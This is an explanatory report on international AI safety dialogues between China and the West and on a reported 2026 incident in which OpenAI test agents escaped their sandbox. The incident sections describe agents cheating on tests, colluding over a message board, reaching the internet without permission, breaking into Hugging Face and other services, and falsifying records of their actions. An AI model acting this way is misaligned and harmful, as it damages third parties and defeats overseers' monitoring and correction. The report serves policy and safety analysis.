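EU and California laws can do little about a model that a Chinese company builds and sells in China. Limits that apply to all frontier developers would need the agreement of both China and the United States. Scientists from China and the West have met since 2023 to work out what such limits might be. Their governments have talked less often and promised less. In September 2026 the Chinese and US governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other, but they have not agreed on any limit on how companies build frontier AI.

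### How unofficial talks work

The main reason for holding unofficial, or Track II, dialogues is that a scientist can suggest a limit on AI, see how people react, and drop it without embarrassing anyone's government. A diplomat who suggests the same limit is making an offer for a whole country, and the other side may demand more or hold the country to it later.

Universities, think tanks and non-profits usually organise the talks between Chinese and Western participants on AI risk. Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began talks on AI and international security in October 2019, four years before the Bletchley summit. They have since held 14 rounds, according to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy.

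Organisers may also promise not to reveal who said what. Tanner and colleagues followed this rule when they summarised a discussion of AI diplomacy in July 2026. They reported that speakers thought China's new World AI Cooperation Organization was mostly for show, but didn't name them. Some of the speakers may have to work with Chinese officials, so they would probably have been more polite in public.

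The conclusions can reach governments directly. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. That account comes from FAR.AI, a research non-profit with close ties to the organisers, so it may be slightly too favourable. Several participants also advise governments and take ideas back to them. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences took part in an early dialogue, and governments later nominated him as one of the experts advising on Bengio's Safety Report.

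Scientists are not completely free to speak. A professor at a Chinese state university would take a considerable risk by signing a statement that contradicted government policy, so a joint statement may show what the Chinese government will tolerate as well as what the signatories believe. This is useful to Western officials trying to guess what Beijing might accept.

### Five dialogues on extreme risks

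The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) focus on the most severe dangers. Bengio and Stuart Russell started them with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both professors at Tsinghua. Yao, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that began as a FAR.AI project, organises the meetings.

| Meeting | Date | Participants included | Main subject |
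|---|---|---|---|
| Oxfordshire | 18–20 October 2023 | Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang | Global action on AI safety |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Bengio, Hinton, Yao | Red lines |
| Venice | September 2024 | Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Xue Lan, Gillian Hadfield | Enforcing the red lines |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Hinton, Yao | AI that escapes its developers' control |
| London | Reported in June 2026 | Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

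The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house, less than two weeks before the Bletchley summit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists 19 authors for the resulting statement. They wanted governments to register the most capable models and require independent audits. Bengio had made similar recommendations to the US Senate that summer.

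In Beijing, the scientists tried to define what nobody should build. In the IDAIS *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they agreed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without human approval;
- seek power for itself;
- help people make weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- deceive its creators.

Silicon UK reported that the signatories compared the task to the Cold War, when scientists and governments worked together to avoid nuclear war. The comparison is encouraging, but a model's tendency to deceive is harder to verify than missile silos, which satellites could photograph. It is also hard to tell when some of the red lines have been crossed. Companies already use AI to help build their next models, with people approving the work. If the AI does most of that work and its human supervisors can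 no longer follow it, their approval becomes a formality, but it is unclear at what point in that change the company has crossed the line.

*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes the Venice meeting, where participants spent three days on proposals to stop developers from crossing the Beijing red lines. They wanted states to agree on emergency preparations before a crisis, because dangerous systems might appear at any time. An international body would coordinate these preparations, and experts and safety authorities would set up incident reporting and contingency plans.

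The Venice group also wanted developers to show their own national authorities that a system would not cross the red lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which printed the statement, describes how countries might then check on each other. The international body could eventually set standards and methods for verifying that each country enforced them, and a country that failed to do so could lose access to the others' markets. The group accepted that this would only be a start. It depends on verification methods that scientists are still developing, so the group asked for more research on them.

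The meeting in Shanghai the following summer focused on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to IDAIS, the participants again urged international cooperation and asked for red lines that countries could verify.

The signatories of the London declaration expected that within a year, people with little technical skill and no state backing would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before. They thought biological misuse would follow soon after, and they treated cyberattacks as a warning of what else might come, including loss of control. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists their priorities as protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening the safeguards on frontier models, and improving evaluations of those models.

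This change of emphasis probably makes agreement easier. A red line on self-improvement would restrict the leading American and Chinese companies, and each government would suspect the other of cheating. Criminals who attack power grids threaten both countries, and neither government would give up anything it values by stopping them. But the two governments also use cyberattacks against each other, so they are unlikely to share everything they know about cyber defense.

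The consensus is also narrower than the famous names suggest. IDAIS brings together scientists who want to reduce extreme risks, so people who find those risks far-fetched have little reason to attend. Its statements show that experts in both countries share the concern, but not how many of their colleagues do. Bengio's Safety Report, which some of the sceptics helped to write, gives governments a fuller picture of the disagreement.

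### What rivals can safely share

Singapore tried a less political approach in 2025 by asking which research everyone would find useful. More than 100 people from universities, companies and governments met there on 26 April. They came from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The resulting report builds on the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark and Dawn Song were on the expert committee that developed it. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the report a living document and invites researchers to comment.

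The Singapore Consensus divides safety research into three areas, as summarised in MLex's *Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety in Singapore-led consensus* (2025):

- assessing the risks of a system;
- developing systems that are safe;
- monitoring and controlling systems after people start using them.

An international list of priorities is most useful if rivals can share some of the results without giving away an advantage. Some methods for monitoring AI agents can be shared this way. Suppose American researchers find a way to detect that an agent has copied itself onto someone else's computers. Sharing the method with a Chinese company would not make the company's next model more capable, but it would make Americans safer from an escaped Chinese agent. China would benefit in the same way if American companies used the method.

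Tests of cyberattack ability are riskier to share. To find out whether a model can break into a power grid, researchers need realistic exercises and a record of which attacks succeed. A rival could use this material to train a better attacker or to learn which weaknesses the testers already know about. Both examples are safety research, but sharing them carries different risks, so governments will have to decide what to share method by method, even after they agree on a research area.

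They can still share a good deal about how to run a test, as the network of government institutes already does. China is not a member of the network, but Tanner and colleagues noted that in July 2026 a Chinese government research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their resources for evaluating models.

### What the governments have said to each other

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They exchanged views on the risks but announced no agreement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not require either country to change how it develops AI, and neither could easily check that the other was complying.

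The next steps came under President Trump, who visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). He and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In September, Chinese and American teams discussed AI alongside trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

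Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The two governments formally established the dialogue, scheduled its next exchange for November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They published almost identical accounts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The most obvious difference is that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". It said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term for the technology, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese government kept calling the technology AI.

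The leaders also disagreed on substance. According to the Chinese account of the talks, Xi wanted AI to stay "always under human control" and proposed that the two countries work together to prevent its misuse (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Trump was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to keep the American lead.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings. An escaped AI agent could look like a deliberate attack by the country it came from, and a quick explanation might stop the other side from retaliating.

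The channel will work only if someone uses it in time. A company may not know for days that its agent has escaped, and its government may hesitate to tell a rival about a weakness in the company's best model. The governments also need to agree on what counts as a serious incident. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

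Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview afterwards, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human. This goes well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, although "involved" could mean anything from careful planning to a quick click. Bessent also called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

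By early December, neither government seemed to have announced that the November round of the dialogue had taken place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### A widening divide

China's World AI Cooperation Organization had no Western members and few African ones when Tanner and colleagues held their discussion. The United States leads a rival group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories by the end of June. After the US government acted against Fable 5, many signatories wanted assurances that they would keep access to American frontier models. Some participants in the discussion worried that the two groups would push other countries to choose sides, and that China and the United States might adopt different technical standards for AI agents.

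Competition over chips continued even during friendly meetings. On the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The Trump administration was also considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

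American officials use chip controls to slow Chinese AI development, and Chinese officials know it. So when an American proposes a limit on training large models in safety talks, people in Beijing can reasonably suspect the same aim. People in Washington are similarly suspicious of Chinese calls for shared rules, because the country that is behind has more to gain if the leader slows down.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

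Despite this rivalry, senior Chinese publications have begun to describe loss of control much as Bengio does. On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the difficulties of governing AI globally. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals people don't expect and could even threaten human survival. The journal repeated the passage on 27 November in a shorter article on its website.

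Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The leadership uses *Qiushi* to tell party officials how it wants them to think about a subject, so an official who raises loss of control can now cite it for support.

The warning is only one sentence in a long essay that also covers faked recordings of politicians, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing also uses the dangers to criticise American policy without naming the United States. Qing blames "individual countries" for export controls and exclusive groups, and says these are seriously eroding the trust needed for joint risk assessments and limits on military AI.

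However, a political motive doesn't make the warning insincere. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of these risks. In the July discussion, some speakers thought Chinese officials would take catastrophic risks seriously only after seeing evidence that AI had matched human abilities in general. The essay fits better with the view of others, who thought new frontier models and American actions had already begun to change officials' minds.

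Qing also gives a practical reason to cooperate. According to the essay, a single flaw in a widely used open-source model harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and incompatible rules on reporting such flaws delayed the response. A common reporting format would have helped everyone affected, whichever country was ahead in AI.

### Do the talks lead to agreements?

Defenders of unofficial talks can point to several ideas that scientists discussed before governments adopted something similar. The Venice group asked for incident reporting and contingency plans in 2024, and two years later Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel. Xi's phrase about human control would fit easily into any IDAIS statement. Participants in the July discussion also noticed that Chinese AI law uses the same risk categories as Bengio's Safety Report: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks.

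None of this proves that the scientists caused the agreements. The Treasury Secretary presented the American side, AI came up during trade talks, and both governments had recently seen what AI agents could do. Officials might well have thought of a hotline without the scientists' help, because Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963.

Sceptics think governments will compete whatever the scientists say. *AI's greatest risk*, an Inquirer opinion article written from Beijing, complains that conferences keep identifying shared dangers and calling for cooperation, and that this apparent consensus hides a paradox. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist at Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, said in a Reuters article republished by AsiaOne that the Trump–Xi summits had served the Chinese leadership's goal "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Kuo was discussing relations as a whole,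 but the AI dialogue could easily drag on in the same way. That would do some harm, because each government could cite the talks as a reason not to do anything else.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis. That forecast gives the unofficial talks a clear purpose, because ministers in a crisis will have days to decide and will choose from whatever plans already exist. Scientists who have argued over definitions for three years and know whom to call in the other country can give ministers better plans.

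So far, the governments have accepted ideas that barely restrict them. An incident channel doesn't slow anyone's research, and a promise to keep humans involved in major military operations still allows much automation. The governments have not adopted any of the Beijing red lines, which would restrict their own companies. The sceptics are right about limits on development, at least for now, but the incident channel is a real gain if the two governments make it work. They could begin by naming the people who will answer it and running a joint exercise that simulates an AI agent escaping. Neither step would require them to share a model or lift export controls.

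## How did researchers and governments respond to the AI agent incidents of 2026?

OpenAI lost control of hundreds of its agents for several days, two months before the US and China agreed to tell each other about AI incidents. The agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, which shut them out a week before OpenAI realised they were its own. OpenAI told the public the next day. Outside researchers published an investigation five weeks later, and the UN's scientific panel published its assessment after two months. The White House responded with a voluntary accord, and California officials decided that the state's incident-reporting law did not apply.

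### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Each model had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI had turned off many of its usual safeguards for these tests.

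The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. But many of the tasks were extremely hard, and some were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Without any human telling them to, they found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and from 11 July broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

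The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answers, obtained by cheating. They kept going because they believed the scoring software would also check how they had found the answers, but OpenAI's version did not check this. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning.

The attack did no major damage to Hugging Face or its customers, according to *'Warning shots' for AI* by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. 80,000 Hours considers loss of control the world's most pressing problem, so it had little reason to play down the harm. It warned that a similar group of agents could do much more damage to a hospital or a bank.

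### Who knew what, and when

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's account and the timeline that 80,000 Hours compiled.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they learned or disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Agents in training are using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team | Agents have caused an outage; the team removes their access, and cyber tests later resume |
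| 13 July | Hugging Face | Locks out the last of the intruders |
| 16 July | The public | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent attacked it, without knowing whose |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI | An alert about its own systems leads it to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 29 July | METR, an outside evaluator | Starts work at OpenAI's offices |
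| 30 July | The public | Anthropic discloses that its models intruded on three real companies during tests |
| 4 August | The public | The UK AI Security Institute discloses that agents in its own tests acted against real targets |
| 26 August | The public | METR and OpenAI publish separate reports |
| 4 September | The public | Independent researchers reveal that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki in May and June |
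| 21 September | UN member states | The UN's scientific panel publishes its brief |

The earliest warning came almost eight weeks before the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Press reports were harsher. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the agents began hacking outside systems.

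The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the warnings never reached the right people, OpenAI needs better internal procedures. It has since introduced automatic alerts, and for the most serious ones staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If executives heard the warnings and ignored them, faster alerts will not help much, and someone outside the company also needs to receive the warnings.

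OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its agents, but it did not use them in these tests. The company estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Even allowing for hindsight, the failure to use the monitors in a test of how well agents can hack is hard to excuse.

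Hugging Face responded better, detecting and stopping the intrusion without help, as KQED reported. It told the public three days after locking out the last agents. The two companies cooperated quickly once OpenAI had made the connection.

### What METR found, and on whose terms

METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI systems. Two of its staff and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 full records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

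About 1,200 agents took part in the message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some agents acted as coordinators and gave others hundreds of assignments. The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, which oversight depends on. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale.

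The investigators also corrected the public account of the models' motive. OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had gone to Hugging Face for the test solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. A developer who believed OpenAI's first explanation might only hide the answers better, which would still leave agents trying to fool the scorer with a reason to break in.

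OpenAI decided what METR could investigate. The agreed period began on 26 June, after the warnings in May. The investigation also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own research systems and the company's handling of the affair. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from the cuts noted in the text.

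METR also acknowledged that its staff worried a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some decisions about editing and redaction. METR stands by its findings, which are not flattering to OpenAI. But an investigator who has to consider future invitations is less independent than one with a legal right of access.

The investigators had also relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the enormous records. METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these would examine whether particular training runs had taught a model to misbehave and whether the developer's fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but METR thinks narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

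### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators need to talk to a company's staff as well as read its records. METR thanked OpenAI employees for answering questions and collecting data during a very busy period. Six weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned METR.

OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an internal investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the decision had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

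The researchers reject this account and say OpenAI put its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, even though talking to METR was part of the job. The three also wrote that the company's messages about their dismissal might make colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the internal investigation or the messages. A company that has just had a serious security failure has good reasons to control sensitive information, such as details of unfixed flaws. But even if the company is right, other employees who have read about the dismissals may well give METR shorter answers next time, or ask a lawyer first.

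Companies could reduce the problem by agreeing with an evaluator beforehand, in writing, on what staff may discuss, and by promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. Terms set by a regulator would be better still, because a company can withdraw its own promise.

### What officials could find out

American officials had little power to demand an explanation. The model that drove the attack was never meant for release, so the voluntary reviews in President Trump's June executive order did not cover it. On 30 July, a coalition of AI leaders wrote that the government had "a limited view" of what frontier models can do. In their letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), they asked the administration to investigate with help from independent auditors.

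California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a confidential channel for these reports. But Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, an official at the office that receives them, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

The threshold for mandatory reporting is hard to meet without a disaster. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois use the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident as California. If an incident has caused no harm, the developer has to report it only if the model used deception and made a catastrophe materially more likely. A company may have to investigate for weeks before it knows whether an incident meets these conditions, although the point of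 a report is to start such an investigation.

Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone is hurt, including in models used only internally. They would keep the first report short so engineers could focus on stopping the problem, and give officials the power to ask for more later. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request is welcome, though a company that has already disclosed its worst incident has less to lose from a stricter rule than a competitor that has not.

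Members of Congress could only write letters at first. Thirty House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions on 10 August. Representative Greg Casar, who led the group, called the answers "insufficient" on 2 September and asked for more information, including the agents' logs. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation on 10 September and called it "reckless" to continue testing after agents had compromised the test environment.

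Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test, but European Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. If she is right, European officials have far more power to get answers than American officials do.

In its own incident, the UK AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of 122 test runs, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. The institute could publish this without a company's permission, but it depended on companies and the US government for access to new models. The Trump administration had blocked American laboratories from giving the institute early access. It lifted the block on 11 October, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

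### The UN panel's brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first short brief to the incident and published an unedited version on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York.

Bengio, co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that three conditions for loss of control had come together outside a laboratory for the first time: a system with the wrong goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), offers two readings of the evidence. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

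The difference matters for policy because better isolation would solve the first problem, at least for a while, but if the second reading is also right, future agents may understand the safeguards and plan around them. The panel refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

The panel had to wait for others to publish what they knew, but its brief came less than four weeks after METR's report, which is fast for the UN. The brief gave ministers a scientific assessment that didn't come from OpenAI or the US government, and Bengio used the incidents in his Security Council speech two days later. It also cited aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where people already learn from accidents through incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

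### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the other signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI.

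The accord is one page long. Each company promises to:

- put "robust internal controls" in place;
- work with an independent outside auditor to check that the controls work;
- set up a committee of its board to study the reports of internal and external auditors.

The companies also said they would try to keep their AI from breaking into systems in unintended ways, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

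The accord has no penalties, but its text leaves open making the steps law later. Amodei described it as only "a start". Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other. He also considered appointing about ten people to oversee AI safety.

Independent researchers seem to have had little part in the accord. Zuckerberg said the company leaders had drafted the list of principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). None of the signatories was an independent scientist. Under the accord, outside auditors report to the company's own board. Bengio and his colleagues had requested similar audits since 2023, but they wanted the auditors to help a government decide whether a system was safe enough.

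Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacks. The companies had also already adopted or promised some of the accord's measures. A board committee could still be useful, because directors who have received an auditor's written warning cannot easily deny later that they were told. This would be an improvement for OpenAI, where the warnings in May apparently never reached the right people.

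On the day of the signing, a Republican objection blocked an alternative in Congress, a bill from Democratic Senator Mark Warner that would have made safety reviews mandatory. Warner promised to keep pushing it (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Separate talks between the parties had also stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

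### The letter from 400 scientists

Two weeks after the accord, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Hinton, published an open letter that called voluntary commitments inadequate. They wanted an international body to set standards for containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. Developers would at first keep advanced models cut off from outside networks, under independent oversight. They would also report every security incident involving a containment failure, and the body would eventually publish these reports.

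David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who helped write the letter, told BetaKit that the group had consulted people who work on AI and on computer security. That may explain why the letter is more specific than many earlier warnings about AI. The letter also asked companies to adopt strict containment immediately, without waiting for governments to create the new body.

LeCun did not sign the letter. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and do not show that AI threatens human existence. But the signatories mostly ask for better engineering and for someone to check it. A person who agrees with LeCun about the cause could therefore support the containment standards, though perhaps not a new international regulator to enforce them.

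Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing and release of models and also collect incident reports. Neither proposal includes a way to persuade the United States to join. Without American companies, the registry would have missed most of that summer's known incidents.

### How quickly each channel worked

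The companies voluntarily disclosed the incidents within days of understanding what had happened. OpenAI's announcement led others to check their own tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed its three intrusions nine days later. OpenAI brought in METR almost as quickly, though METR took another four weeks to publish.

The official channels took longer. Congress was still asking for OpenAI's logs in September, and the UN panel's brief and the accord both came about two months after the disclosure. Some facts also took months to become public. In May and June, OpenAI agents made roughly 17,000 edits to an obscure German programming wiki, which they used to share answers and ways around restrictions. The public learned this in September only because independent researchers found the evidence. A week later, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also attacked RubyGems, a software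 service, two months before they attacked Hugging Face.

Other developers and governments might have checked their own tests before July if OpenAI had told them in May that its agents could reach the internet and leave messages for one another. No shared system existed for such a warning. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but the monitor relies on news reports. Its entry on the wiki incident, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), dates from 6 September, too late to warn anyone.

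Twenty-two countries initially signed Norway and Finland's call for mandatory testing and shared incident reporting. At the AI safety summit in Bridgetown on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres also urged countries to learn from each other's serious incidents. Participants at a September meeting at UN headquarters discussed why companies might still hesitate to report incidents. According to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), an early report based on incomplete facts could expose a company to lawsuits. One solution is a "safe harbour", which would limit the legal risk of reporting early.

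Haoliang Xu, a senior UN official, argued at the same meeting that a break-in by an AI agent should have legal consequences, just as if a human had done it. A safe harbour that excused the break-in itself would remove much of a company's reason to prevent the next one. Governments could instead protect only the reporting. Nobody could then use a warning the company gave promptly against it in court, but victims could still claim compensation.

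## Has the cooperation changed what governments and companies do?

Cooperation has changed policy. The clearest case is the frontier safety framework, which researchers proposed in 2023 and which large developers in California must now publish by law. Studies of companies' voluntary promises found large gaps between what they promised and what they did. OpenAI had made several public safety promises before its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the promises alone did not prevent a loss of control. Nobody has shown that the cooperation as a whole made AI safer.

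### Output, uptake and effect

The cooperation's output, uptake and effect are different things, though people who argue about it often confuse them. Output is what the participants produce, such as a report or a declaration. Uptake means that a government or company adopts an idea. Effect means that people face less risk as a result. California's working group, for example, produced a report that recommended incident reporting, and legislators took up the idea in SB 53. The effect would be preventing an accident because a developer had learned from someone else's incident report, but nobody has yet identified such a case.

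Reports are easy to count, and researchers can often compare drafts to see whether recommendations were adopted. It is much harder to show that the cooperation changed behavior or reduced risk, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the Bletchley summit. Companies might have done the same tests anyway. Catastrophes are rare, so a year without one proves little. Models also became far more capable over the same period, which probably increased the risk whatever the summits did. Comparing companies that signed a commitment with those that refused doesn't help much, since the ones that already cared about safety were probably more willing to sign.

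The next best evidence is a company's own account of acting on a promise. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had developed more accurate filters against chemical and biological misuse to comply with its own safety policy. The promise plausibly led to a better safeguard, but the account comes from the company that made the promise, and it doesn't show how many attacks the filters prevented.

### How the frontier safety framework became law

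METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea behind frontier safety frameworks on 26 September 2023 in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A good policy would cover:

- limits, meaning the test results that would show it is unsafe to go further;
- the protections that the developer needs before it reaches those limits;
- evaluations that catch warning signs early enough;
- the response if protections are not ready, including a pause;
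- accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the developer keeps to the policy.

If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, its developer would need controls that reliably stopped users from getting this help, and security strong enough to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights. The developer could not deploy the model without the controls, even to its own staff, and would have to stop developing more models with that ability if it lacked the security.

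Anthropic published the first such policy a week before METR's post, but METR had already been discussing the idea with several parties and later credited itself with introducing it. The two organisations evidently developed the idea at about the same time, and the public record doesn't show exactly who contributed what.

The link to the British government is clearer. METR's post mentions that Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and a California state senator had already discussed responsible scaling. A month later, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) put "responsible capability scaling" first in a list of nine safety practices. Under this practice, companies would set risk thresholds and prepare to pause if their safeguards were not ready. Six of the other practices came from promises companies had made to the White House in July. Responsible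 scaling was not among those promises, so METR and Anthropic are its most likely source.

The UK government called its list a menu and did not require companies to follow it. However, leading companies published their safety policies the same day, after Donelan had asked them to the month before, according to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set risk thresholds and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model. The 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these commitments with the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already contained the same main elements. The commitments therefore extended those elements to the other signatories. Anthropic says its rivals adopted their frameworks partly because of its example, but it has an interest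 in claiming the credit.

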